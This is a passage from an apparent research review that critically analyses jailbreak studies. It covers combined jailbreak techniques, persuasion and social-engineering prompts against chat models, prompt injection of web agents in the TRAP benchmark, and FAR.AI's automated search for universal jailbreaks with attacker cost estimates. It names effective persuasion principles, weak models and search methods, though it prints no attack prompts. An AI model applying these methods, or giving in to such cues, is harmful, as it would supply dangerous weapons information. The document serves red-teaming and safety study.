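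The researchers also calculated each pair's success rate only on prompts where both techniques had survived, but calculated the single rates on all 520, which could bias the comparison. Suppose a technique works on 30% of simple requests and 10% of complicated ones, with equal numbers of each, for an overall rate of 20%. If a second technique survives the rewriting only when the request is simple, a pair that succeeds on 25% of the simple requests will pass the test, even though the first technique alone succeeds on 30% of them. The bias could also make a pair look less effective than it is. Comparing the single techniques with the pair on the same subset of requests would remove the bias.

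Even a sound result on this test would not show whether combining two techniques works better than trying them in turn, a baseline that Bugnot and colleagues did not use. Trying both techniques succeeds on at least as many requests as using the better one alone, so the share of pairs that beat this stricter baseline on the same requests cannot be larger than the share that beat the better technique.

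Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, also tested a complete set of combinations, but a much smaller one, and their results suggest the opposite. They wrote four role-play prompts and divided each into three parts: a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the answer. They tested all eight ways of including or leaving out these parts, keeping the wording and order otherwise unchanged. They ran the tests on four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 457 harmful requests from two public benchmarks.

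Averaged over three of the models, the plain requests got harmful answers 13.9% of the time. Adding only the persona raised this rate by 3.7 percentage points, adding only the scenario raised it by 5.4, and adding only the closing instructions raised it by 12.5. With the scenario and the instructions together, the rate was 65.8%, and with the full prompt it was 80.2%.

Trying the parts in turn could not produce gains this large. The three parts alone had success rates of 17.6%, 19.3% and 26.4%. Even if no two of them worked on the same request, trying them in turn would succeed on 63.3% of requests, compared with 80.2% for the full prompt. The scenario and instructions without the persona succeeded on 65.8% when combined, while their separate rates add up to 45.7%.

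Chowdhury and colleagues measured how far the parts depended on one another with an interaction term. Write H for the rate of harmful answers, with S for the scenario, U for the closing instructions and 0 for the plain request. The interaction is

[H(S and U) − H(U)] − [H(S) − H(0)].

The first bracket is what the scenario adds when the instructions are already there, and the second is what it adds to a plain request. The interaction is the first minus the second, so it would be zero if the scenario added the same amount in both settings. Across all four models it was 35.0 points, because the scenario added 38.4 points with the instructions and only 3.4 without them. When the researchers included the persona throughout, the interaction fell to −9.2 points. The persona and one other part already got the models to comply with many of the requests, which left less for the third part to add.

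The researchers marked 9,302 of their 58,496 graded replies as ambiguous, and had counted most of these as harmful. They also recalculated the results assuming that every ambiguous label, and every label in the "other" category, turned out in the least favourable way. Adding the scenario to the instructions would still have increased harmful answers by at least 9.9 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario by at least 17.9. But the benefit of the persona could disappear, and either interaction could change sign.

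This is evidence about combining techniques only if each part of a prompt counts as a technique. The researchers wrote each prompt as a whole and then took it apart. A scenario without instructions about what to do in it may be an incomplete prompt that nobody would use as an attack, which could explain why the parts look weak alone. By contrast, each of the 12 techniques that Bugnot and colleagues tested was meant to work by itself.

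### Adding a technique to an attack that already works

An attacker with one very effective technique has less reason to look for a second. *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (Addagada, 2026) tested such a case on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The first technique was a published prompt format that exploits in-context learning, and the second was an instruction to answer in a language other than English. Earlier research had found that models refuse fewer harmful requests in languages that are rare in their safety training, so the two techniques might be expected to work better together than alone.

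The test used 30 requests about general harms and 30 about financial crime, each asked once under every condition. Plain requests in English succeeded at most 6.7% of the time. With the prompt format, the rate in English rose to between 80% and 100%, depending on the model and the set of requests. Addagada then repeated the attack with the answer in Spanish, Hindi and Arabic, which gave 12 results to compare with English (two models, two sets of requests and three languages). Success was lower than in English in 11 of the 12. In the other, the rates were nearly equal, at 100% against 96.7% in English. The largest drop was from 100% to 33%.

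If the language made no difference, each of the 12 results would be equally likely to fall above or below its English counterpart. The probability of at least 11 falling below would then be 13/4,096, or about 0.3%, which is the significance figure that Addagada reports. But the 12 comparisons aren't independent, as that calculation assumes, because three languages share each English result. An unusually high or low English result can therefore push three comparisons in the same direction. Averaging the languages within each model and set of requests leaves four comparisons. All four averages fall below the English results, which would happen by chance 6.25% of the time.

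The largest drops don't depend on this test. For the fall from 100% to 33%, the 95% intervals are 88–100% and 19–51%, which are far from overlapping. Addagada also repeated the experiment with 20 requests per condition and had a judge from another company grade the replies alongside the original Gemini judge. The two judges agreed on 93.1% of 377 verdicts, and the general decline appeared again, including the largest drop. An odd judge or a single unlucky run is therefore unlikely to explain the decline.

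The reason for the decline is less certain. Addagada suggests that the prompt format had already overcome most refusals, so changing the language could add little, and that the models wrote vaguer answers in languages they handled less well. The judge required a specific, usable answer, so it marked vague ones as failures. Weaker language skills can't fully explain the largest drop, which was for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the financial requests, because the model ignored the language instruction and replied in English in 78–89% of the Spanish and Arabic conditions. Addagada's explanation for these cases is that the instruction acted as an extra warning sign and made the model more likely to refuse.

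The experiment also tested a weaker version of the language technique than most earlier research did. Earlier studies usually translated the harmful request itself, which can take it outside the text that safety training covers. Addagada left the whole prompt in English and changed only the language of the answer, so a model trained to recognise harmful requests in English could still recognise these. Addagada also did not test the language instruction without the prompt format. This gap matters less than the missing baselines in the study of gpt-oss-20b, because in 11 of the 12 comparisons the combination did worse than the prompt format alone. In those 11, it fell short of the best-single baseline however well the language instruction would have done by itself.

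Without the missing test, we cannot draw any conclusion about combining two weak techniques. An attack that already succeeds on every request cannot improve, and one that succeeds on 97% can gain only three percentage points. On Addagada's general-harm requests, the success rate could rise by only 10 to 20 points. A second technique could add nothing there and still substantially improve a first technique that worked on 20% of requests.

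### Why the studies disagree

The choice of which combinations to test explains much of the difference between the 2023 results and those from the full grid of pairs. Wei and colleagues chose techniques to exploit two weaknesses they had already identified, and wrote the combined prompts themselves. Bugnot and colleagues tested every pair, including those that nobody would expect to work. On one of their models, seven to 18 pairs, or between one in 20 and one in seven, produced a gain. A researcher who tested only those pairs would have reported that combining techniques always helps.

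Tests on newer models gave similar results. Timm and colleagues found that combinations chosen by experts beat random ones on every model tested, partly because the random ones often included techniques that had no effect or weakened the attack.

Choosing combinations by hand is acceptable if the question is what a capable attacker could achieve, since attackers also choose. It becomes a problem when researchers present the chosen cases as typical, or when they choose by looking at the results. If 132 combinations all had a true success rate of 20% and a researcher tested each on 32 requests, the best would probably score close to 40% by luck. Its score would fall to around 20% in a second test on new requests. The strongest attacks that Wei and colleagues found kept their high success rates on the 317 new requests, but no comparable retest exists for the pairs that passed in the full grid.

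Researchers also built the prompts differently. Someone writing a combined prompt by hand can adjust the wording until the parts fit together, whereas the automated procedure for the 132 pairs made no repairs. This explains only some of the disappointing results, because most of the pairs that kept both techniques still did no better than the stronger technique alone.

The effect of the target model is harder to separate from the other differences between the studies. The 2023 experiment used models from that year, the full grid used models chosen for their weaker protections, and the tests on gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 used models released in 2025. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026. The role-play experiment, also from 2026, found large gains from combining techniques on recent open-weight models, while the full grid found few gains on old ones. The studies therefore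 don't show that combining worked on old models and stopped working on newer ones.

A model's age doesn't have a consistent effect, even within a single model family. Bugnot and colleagues judged GPT-3.5 Turbo more susceptible to combined attacks than their other two targets, whereas the combinations in the 2023 study failed on it almost completely. The choice of techniques probably explains the difference. Every combination in the table above, and both of the larger ones, contained an encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read, while many of the 132 pairs used only ordinary language. A less capable model may be easier to persuade but harder to attack with disguised requests. Measuring the effect of age would require running one fixed set of techniques, alone and together, on older and newer models from the same developer, which none of these studies did.

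How a study defines success also affects which combinations look effective. The 2023 study accepted any harmful answer that stayed on topic, the full grid required the answer to fulfil the request, and the Gemini study required it to be specific enough to use. A second technique that reduces refusals but makes answers worse will look helpful under the 2023 study's definition and may look counterproductive under the Gemini study's. In the role-play experiment, two pairs had nearly identical refusal rates (23.6% and 23.7%), so a judge that looked only for refusals would have rated them equal, but one pair produced harmful answers to 50.5% of requests and the other to 65.8%.

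The choice of evaluation procedure can reverse a ranking of attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that one family of attacks ranked first under one procedure and last under another. Two attacks also swapped places when the researchers changed the number and arrangement of attempts. When the researchers repeatedly sent harmful requests with no jailbreak, they measured a 100% success rate by checking for refusal phrases and a 50% rate by using a model to grade the content of the answers. One study could therefore report a 20-point gain and another a 20-point loss partly because they scored answers differently, even if the attacks behaved identically.

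None of the experiments on combinations shows which use of several attempts works best. An attacker who has three attempts could use three techniques in turn, one combination three times, or the best single technique three times. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports the best of several attempts should show that a new jailbreak beats simply asking again, and the same idea applies to combinations. For a technique that works 34% of the time, three attempts could yield anything from 34%, if it always fails on the same requests, to 1 − 0.66³ = 71%, if it has the same chance on every request. The 2023 experiment doesn't show where its single techniques fall in this range, because it took only one reply to each prompt. It did sample five replies per request for the strongest combinations on GPT-4, though not for the single techniques in them. The combinations' average success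 rates were 84% and 74%, compared with 94% and 69% in the main test.

A better experiment would test every request with each technique alone and with each combination, allow the same number of attempts each time, and then retest whatever did best on new requests. The role-play study comes closest. It tested every subset of its parts on the same requests, and its gains were large enough to show, without further assumptions, that the combination did better than trying the parts in turn. However, those parts came from prompts that were designed to be used whole. Nobody has yet used this design to test a broad set of techniques that each work alone.

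## Experiments on persuasion and social-engineering prompts

Persuasion is easier to study in isolation than most techniques, because researchers can compare a persuasive prompt with a nearly identical one that lacks the persuasive cue. The early studies found high success rates but did not make this comparison, and much of the success may have come from the number of attempts.

### Forty techniques from social science

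*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists 40 persuasion techniques for testing language models, grouped into 13 strategies and based on research on human persuasion in psychology, sociology, communication and marketing. The list includes honest techniques, such as citing evidence or pointing out what other people do, and dishonest ones, such as threats and misrepresentation.

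In the first test, a language model rewrote 42 harmful requests 20 times with each technique, producing 33,600 prompts. GPT-3.5 blocked the plain requests but answered some of the rewritten ones in all 14 categories of harm. Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority worked best, succeeding on over 60% of prompts in some categories, while threats had little effect. The ranking also changed with the subject. For example, logical appeals did well on requests for unlicensed legal advice but less well on political campaigning.

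The best-known result comes from a second test, on 50 requests. Zeng and colleagues tried one technique after another on each request until something worked, going through the whole list up to ten times, for a maximum of 400 prompts per request. They got answers to 92% of requests from Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-4, and 94% from GPT-3.5. A persistent user with a list of techniques could therefore have got through, but the result is weak evidence of how strong any one technique is. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of only 0.63% per attempt is enough to reach 92% after 400 attempts. The researchers compared persuasion with other automated attacks, but not with 400 repeats of the plain request.

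The researchers also suggested that more capable models may be easier to persuade because they understand the arguments better. After three passes through the list, though, GPT-4 had answered 88% of the requests and GPT-3.5 had answered 86%, a difference of one request in 50. Two Claude models answered none, which the researchers thought might be because Anthropic uses AI feedback in training.

A shorter list comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who described seven principles of influence:

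- authority, or deference to experts and officials
- commitment, or staying consistent with what one has already agreed to
- liking
- reciprocity, or returning favours
- scarcity, which includes time pressure
- social proof, or doing what others do
- unity, or favouring one's own group

In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam (2025) rewrote 520 harmful requests once for each persuasion principle and sent the rewrites to six open-weight models. The success rate rose on all six, for example from 0.8% to 29.4% on Phi-4 and from 20.0% to 45.8% on Llama 3.

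A request counted as answered if any of its seven persuasive versions worked, whereas the plain request had one attempt. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, seven independent tries at the plain requests would get answers to at most 79% of them on Llama 3. Persuasion achieved 45.8%, so the extra attempts alone could explain the rise. The same is true of Vicuna and DeepSeek-R1. On Phi-4, Llama 2 and Gemma, seven plain tries would get answers to at most 5%, 10% and 14% of requests, but the persuasive prompts reached 28–30%. Repetition can't account for that, but other changes in wording may, because the rewriting did more than add a persuasion principle to each request.

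### The Wharton experiments

In a preliminary study led from the Wharton School, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, including Cialdini, tested GPT-4o mini on matched pairs of prompts, with and without persuasion (*Call Me A Jerk*, 2025). The prompts made requests such as asking the model to insult the user. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied 33.4% of the time without persuasion and 72.1% with it.

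The group has since replaced that study with a larger one. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Each prompt asked how to make one of six regulated substances. For each of seven persuasion principles, the researchers wrote a persuasive prompt and a control with similar length, tone and context. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. The models complied with 35.3% of the control prompts and 51.3% of the persuasive ones.

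| Principle | Control | With the principle | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |

There is strong evidence that persuasion raises compliance. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The size of the effect is harder to interpret. After a pilot, the researchers kept substances that the models neither always refused nor always explained, so the results apply to borderline requests and may not extend to ones that models refuse firmly. The figures also include partial answers, according to *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), a news article based partly on interviews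 with the researchers.

The controls all asked for the same six substances, yet compliance ranged from 19% to 57%, a wider spread than the largest effect in the table. The context around a request evidently matters at least as much as the persuasive cue. In the example that Meincke and colleagues publish for commitment, the control is the bare request with no context. If that example is typical, the bare request worked 47% of the time, more often than the persuasive prompts for authority, unity, liking and reciprocity. Matched controls are the right way to find out whether a cue has any effect, but someone deciding whether to use the cue would need the comparison with the bare request.

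Commitment has the largest effect, but judging by that example, its persuasive and control prompts are also the least closely matched. The persuasive version includes an earlier exchange in which the model answers a milder request, and the control doesn't. The effect may come from the model continuing the pattern of its previous answer rather than from anything like a wish to be consistent. A control with an earlier answer on an unrelated technical subject would help distinguish these explanations.

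Persuasion also increased compliance in newer models, but only by 16 percentage points, compared with 39 for GPT-4o mini. Part of that drop may be due to the harder requests. The newer models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned that the user was flattering them. In Dolan's article, two of the researchers say that compliance plummets when a newer model detects a tactic, and that they had to make their cues less conspicuous. The 16-point increase therefore comes from prompts that the researchers had already adapted to these models.

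All three models are also the smaller, cheaper members of their families. In the red-team study described earlier, single-message persuasion rarely worked on the stronger Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. That study used different requests, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they give no reason to expect a 16-point gain on the strongest models.

### Persuasion as one layer among several

Two studies from 2026 test persuasion in combined attacks. In *Before the Script, Set the Stage*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined persuasion with a simulated background situation that stayed consistent over as many as four turns. An automated search chose among 18 kinds of influence for each turn. On 80 harmful requests, the full attack succeeded 100% of the time on Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 98.8% on DeepSeek-V3.2, 75.0% on GLM-4.7, 58.8% on GPT-5.1 and 42.5% on gpt-oss-120b. Two attacks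 that did not rely on persuasion did better on gpt-oss-120b, at 52.5% and 46.3%.

The researchers tested the attack without the setting on only one model, GLM-4.7. Success fell from 75.0% to 68.8%, or from 60 requests to 55. Treating the two runs as separate samples gives a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −8 to +20 points, so the setting may have added nothing. In the paper's tests of defences, the attack scored 70.0% on the same model with no defence, so running the experiment again can apparently change the result nearly as much as removing the setting did.

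Removing some kinds of influence had a larger effect. Success fell to 56.2% without the group that makes the task concrete and to 57.5% without the offer of a reward. Making a task concrete is hardly persuasion in the ordinary sense. The finding resembles that of the role-play experiment, in which closing instructions about the task had more effect on their own than the persona or the scenario. Chen and colleagues did not test the setting with all persuasion removed, so their results can't show how much persuasion contributes to the combination.

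The success rates may be too high. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the replies during the search, and a score of 5 out of 5 counted as success, which gave an average success rate of 79.2% across the six targets. When the same model later rescored nearly all the final replies, it gave a 5 to only 54.1%. The researchers warn against comparing these figures, because the judge's scores also steered the search. Still, a search that stops at the first top score will sometimes stop at a reply the judge scored too high and count it as a success.

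*PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to attack other models over up to five turns and to choose from the list of 40 persuasion techniques at each turn. The targets were four small, older open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The attack's success rate averaged 87.29%, compared with 86.23% for the best rival, a trained multi-turn attack with no explicit list of persuasion techniques.

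Even this difference of 1.06 points depends on how the results are averaged. The paper gives equal weight to three sets of requests, although one has 288 and another has 55. If every request counts equally, the gap shrinks to about half a point, or ten of the 2,172 pairings of request and model, and the rival comes out ahead on Llama 3.1. The two attacks also differ in their training. Feng and colleagues removed four parts of their training method in turn, and success fell each time, but none of these tests removed the list of techniques.

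The study also shows little need for a long conversation. Between 63% and 71% of requests succeeded on the first message, depending on the target, partly because the attacker's training rewarded early success.

The rival attack's 86% success rate left room for a gain of only 14 percentage points, so a vocabulary of persuasion might still help more when added to a weaker attack or used against a more resistant model.

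### Which principle works on which model

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether different persuasion principles work on different models in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*. TRAP concerns prompt injection, not jailbreaks. An AI agent carries out a task on a copy of a popular website where an attacker has planted persuasive text, and the attack succeeds if the agent clicks through to the attacker's site. The researchers used an unusually balanced design, testing six models on every combination of Cialdini's seven principles, five other techniques and 18 tasks, or 630 attacks per model.

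Of the 3,780 attacks, 948 (25%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 13% on GPT-5 to 43% on DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues report the results for each principle as a share of the 948 successes. For example, social proof accounted for 18.1% and unity for 10.4%.

A principle's share of successful attacks depends on how well the other principles worked and how often testers used each one, so it does not show how often that principle succeeds. If testers used all seven principles equally often, each would have a share of 14.3% whether they all worked every time or once in a hundred attempts. TRAP used each principle in 540 attacks, so the success rates are easy to calculate. Social proof succeeded in 172 attacks (31.9%) and unity in 99 (18.3%).

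The difference between share of successes and success rate is greater for pairs. The best pairings of a principle with another technique each account for only about 4–5% of successes, but each succeeded in roughly 35–44% of the 108 attacks that used it. Because every attack combined a principle with another technique, the results can't show what either would have achieved alone.

The leading principle varied between models. Social proof and consistency (Cialdini's commitment) had the largest shares on GPT-5, authority on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and reciprocity on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Some of these differences rest on few cases. GPT-5, for example, had 80 successes, an average of about 11 per principle.

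Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam call such a pattern a model's persuasive fingerprint, but the patterns differ between studies. They ranked unity first for DeepSeek-R1, while authority came first in TRAP, although the two studies may have used different versions of the model. Reciprocity ranked last for five of the six models Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam tested. Unity came last overall in TRAP but had the second-largest effect in the Wharton experiments. The studies also worded the principles differently, and Meincke and colleagues caution that the effects they measured varied substantially with the wording and shouldn't be read as a ranking.

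The profiles in *PsychJail* have a different weakness, because the attacking model chose which techniques to use and never used 13 of the 40. The results therefore reflect which techniques it learned to select as well as which ones worked. Feng and colleagues offer labels such as "rationalist" for Llama 3.1 as conjecture.

### What it means to persuade a model

Meincke and colleagues call the models' behaviour "parahuman", because it resembles human responses to social pressure even though the models lack human experience. People also resist a tactic once they notice it, and the newer models seem to do the same.

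Like Giarrusso and colleagues, the researchers attribute the effect to training text, in which cues such as a favour or an expert's request often precede compliance. They add that human raters reward replies that seem polite and cooperative, which may strengthen the pattern. There is little direct evidence for this explanation. Zeng and colleagues suggest the same cause and note that the word "persuasion" appears over 1.5 million times in one widely used collection of training text, but the frequency of a word is weak evidence of how often people in that text give in.

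In Dolan's article, two of the researchers say that telling a model that a survey of people favoured an action made the model more likely to take it, while a survey of AIs had no effect. People are influenced most by social proof from others like themselves, so a model applying that principle to its own situation should have given the survey of AIs some weight. Responding only to the survey of people looks more like a pattern copied from human writing. But the article gives no numbers, and a survey of people may be better evidence that an action is acceptable.

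For most purposes the two accounts predict the same behaviour, since a model that imitates human responses well enough will react to each principle much as people do. Testing models before and after post-training would help show where the effect comes from. Meincke and colleagues argue that the effect arises below the level of explicit reasoning, because persuasion still worked on models that reason. But they ran all three models with reasoning switched on, so they can't say whether reasoning made the models easier or harder to persuade.

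A rival explanation is based on competing objectives rather than social psychology. Many persuasive prompts contain information, such as the user's profession or purpose, that a model trained to help with legitimate requests should take into account. If that information is false, as in the pretexts people use in real misuse, the model has still judged the request reasonably from the evidence it had.

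Several results fit this explanation. Logical appeals and endorsements worked better than threats in the first large test. On Llama 3.1, *PsychJail*'s logical appeals succeeded in 53% of the turns that used them before a jailbreak, compared with 2% for appeals to shared values. The wide spread among the Wharton controls also suggests that models respond strongly to context even without persuasive pressure.

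But apparent legitimacy can't explain everything. Praise, time pressure and a personal tie to the person asking reveal almost nothing about the purpose of a request, yet they raised compliance by 7, 9 and 22 points over matched controls. A result from GLM-4.7 also seems to count against the explanation, but it is harder to interpret. The attack succeeded slightly more often without appeals to legitimacy (77.5% against 75.0%), but the simulated setting still supplied a role and an institutional reason for the request, so the prompts may have looked just as legitimate as before.

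Persuasion most plausibly works partly by making requests look acceptable and partly by triggering learned patterns of compliance. To separate the two, researchers could record the model's estimate of the user's purpose alongside its answer. If praise raises compliance without changing that estimate, it is not working by making the request look acceptable.

The distinction also matters for combined attacks. The effects of two false credentials would probably overlap, since both make the request look legitimate, whereas the effects of a false credential and an appeal to friendship might add together. None of these experiments tested each principle alone and in pairs with matched controls, which would be needed to check this.

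## Large-scale tests of combined attacks on released models

A program can try far more combinations than a person could write. In 2024, the WildTeaming project collected jailbreak techniques from real chatbot conversations and recombined them automatically. Best-of-N Jailbreaking, also from 2024, used a program to send randomly altered versions of a request until one worked. In the summer of 2026, Timm and colleagues used automated recombination to compare the flagship models of four companies.

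### How FAR.AI built its test

Most of FAR.AI's 67 techniques come from papers, public code and online forums. The researchers usually kept the idea but rewrote the prompt, because companies tend to block the exact wording of a well-known jailbreak. Twenty-three of the techniques carry the harmful request, 21 support it, and 17 transform the text or convert it to another medium. The other six are fixed follow-up messages that the tester sends after the model's first reply.

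Each attack used one of 23 request-carrying techniques, a selection from 21 supporting ones, at most one transformation and at most one follow-up. The researchers ruled out stacked transformations because models often can't read the result. An attack can include or leave out each supporting technique, which allows 2²¹ selections, or about 2.1 million. Combined with the 23 request-carrying techniques, these give about 48 million attacks before adding any transformation or follow-up. With those included and invalid combinations removed, the total was over 100 million.

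Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 attacks at random from this space. A red-teamer (someone who attacks systems with permission to find their weaknesses) chose another 500 based on experience of what usually works, not knowledge of a particular target. Each of the 23 request-carrying techniques appeared in roughly 43 of the random attacks and 22 of the red-teamer's.

The test used 360 requests that the target models should refuse, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests were openly malicious. The other half were technical questions about information too dangerous to provide whatever reason the user gave. Outside specialists reviewed the technical questions.

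Running all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 prompts per model, so the researchers filtered the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and domain. An attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests, and then on at least 12 of 24 new ones. The researchers ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain. Any attack that succeeded on at least 54 of them (75%) counted as a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most requests in a domain.

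The first stage uses only eight requests per attack to discard weak attacks, and it loses few strong ones. An attack with a 75% chance of success on each request succeeds on at least four of the eight about 97% of the time, while one with a 30% chance does so only 19% of the time. The final counts are probably too low because the automated graders missed about a quarter of the real jailbreaks in a sample that people had labelled.

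### The results

The table shows how many attacks were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, and the average cost of finding one by random search.

| Model | Random search (1,000 attacks) | Expert choice (500 attacks) | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
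| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Repeated attempts can't explain these results. When the researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times with no jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. By contrast, Llama 2 answered 83% of plain requests at least once in fifty attempts.

The raw counts understate the expert's advantage, because the expert set was half the size of the random one. Per attack tried, the expert found universal jailbreaks 12 times as often as random selection did on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expert attacks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. But they did not reveal new kinds of weakness. The success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains,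 so the domains that were weak against one set were nearly always weak against the other.

The 385 universal jailbreaks exploit fewer than 385 separate weaknesses. The expert kept reusing the same favoured techniques, so many of the successful attacks are similar, and a developer might stop dozens of them with one fix.

Neither search found a universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models. For biology, the full results don't support the claim in FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. The expert's attacks on the older Grok 4.3 had included ten universal jailbreaks in biology. On Grok 4.5 they included none in biology, but a similar number or more in each of the other domains.

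Filters outside the model probably account for much of the difference. All four companies' systems blocked more than 80% of the plain biological requests before the model wrote anything. The systems running Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked none of the plain explosives requests, and universal jailbreaks worked on both models in that domain.

Anthropic's system blocked every plain request to Claude Fable 5 in all five domains, so the model's zero reflects the strength of the whole product and provides little evidence about its refusal training. By contrast, OpenAI's system let through at least 97% of the plain chemical requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, so either the model itself refused nearly all of them or a later check caught the answers. These block rates are for requests without a jailbreak, and disguised requests may have got past the filters more often.

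A system that refused everything would also score zero on this test, because FAR.AI included no harmless requests. Overblocking has already disrupted research. According to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that credits models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. The index also includes a test of whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques.

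### How much combining contributed

Timm and colleagues did not run the techniques alone, so their counts can't show how many of the universal jailbreaks needed more than one. What they measured instead was each technique's marginal effect in the random set:

S(attacks with the technique) − S(attacks without it),

where S is the average success rate. Since the program chose supporting techniques independently of one another, the two groups of attacks should be similar in every other respect. Some techniques raised the success rate, some made almost no difference and some lowered it. The expert had mostly picked techniques from the first group. Certain techniques helped on both of the weaker models and in every domain, while the effects of others varied.

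A marginal effect is an average over everything else in the attack, so it may not reveal an interaction between techniques. Suppose a technique raises success by ten points when the attack also contains a persona and lowers it by ten points when it doesn't. If half of the attacks contain a persona, the marginal effect is zero, even though the technique changes the success rate in both cases. Finding such interactions would take the kind of comparison that Chowdhury and colleagues made between the parts of role-play prompts.

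The random and expert attacks used the 23 request-carrying techniques about equally often, so what each set added to those techniques must explain most of the difference in yield. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the yield was 1.8% for the random attacks and 46.2% for the expert attacks. But the expert's additions may not have strengthened the attacks at all. If about half of the request-carrying techniques were already universal jailbreaks by themselves, the expert's additions would only have left them intact, while the random additions would have made most of them fail.

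Most of the pairs that Bugnot and colleagues tested did worse than the stronger technique alone, which makes this a realistic possibility. Testing each of the 23 request-carrying techniques on its own would have settled the question and added less than 2% to the number of attacks.

### What the dollar figures measure

The $58 and $278 figures are the total spent on testing each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and collection of techniques.

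Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would pay to find one jailbreak and stop. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, and runs the promising ones on 103, which is enough to tell an 85% success rate from a 75% one with the usual margins of error. The expected cost is

c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (n / W) × D.

Here c is the price of one attempt, s is the share of candidates that pass the short test, n is the number of candidates, W is the number expected to pass both tests, and D is a correction for near-duplicates. If 10% pass the short test, the attacker needs an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate instead of 103. If ten of 1,000 candidates are working jailbreaks, the attacker will try about 100 candidates before finding one. At five cents an attempt, that costs about $88 before the correction for near-duplicates.

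D depends on how many techniques the working jailbreaks share. It is 1 if they share none and 10 if ten equally reliable jailbreaks all use the same techniques. If each pair of the ten shares half of its techniques, D is (10 + 90 × 0.5)/10 = 5.5, and the estimate rises from $88 to about $480.

This correction is hard to justify in an estimate of the attacker's cost. An attacker picking at random from a pool of 1,000 will find one of ten working jailbreaks just as quickly if the ten resemble one another. Similarity matters more to the developer, who can block ten near-copies more easily than ten unrelated attacks. The corrected figure is a better measure of how exposed the model is, and the attacker's actual cost would be lower.

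With the correction, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro across the domains other than biology. Skipping the short test would make the search roughly five to eleven times as expensive. The two methods rank the models in the same order but rank the domains differently. For Grok 4.5, cyberattacks are the cheapest domain by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of the four by the corrected estimate, at $206.

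FAR.AI claims that costs differ more than a hundredfold between models, but it compares simple averages for the weaker models with a lower bound from the corrected formula for the stronger ones. Applying the corrected formula to all the models puts that lower bound at 139 times Grok 4.5's cost for chemical weapons and 69 times its cost for cyberattacks. The gap is still very large, and the true gap could be larger.

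### What zero in 1,000 means

Failing to find a universal jailbreak in a random sample limits how common they can be. If a share p of all the valid combinations work, a sample of 1,000 misses every one of them with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%.

So with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of the combinations are universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In a space of 100 million combinations, that could still be almost 300,000 universal jailbreaks. If one combination in 10,000 worked, there would be 10,000 of them, and a random search of this size would miss them all nine times out of ten.

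The limit is looser for any one request-carrying technique, because each appeared in only about 43 random attacks. Zero successes in 43 attacks can't rule out that a technique works in 6% of its combinations. The expert's 500 attacks weren't a random sample, so they don't tighten these limits, but they show that a set of attacks that was highly effective on two flagship models failed on two others.

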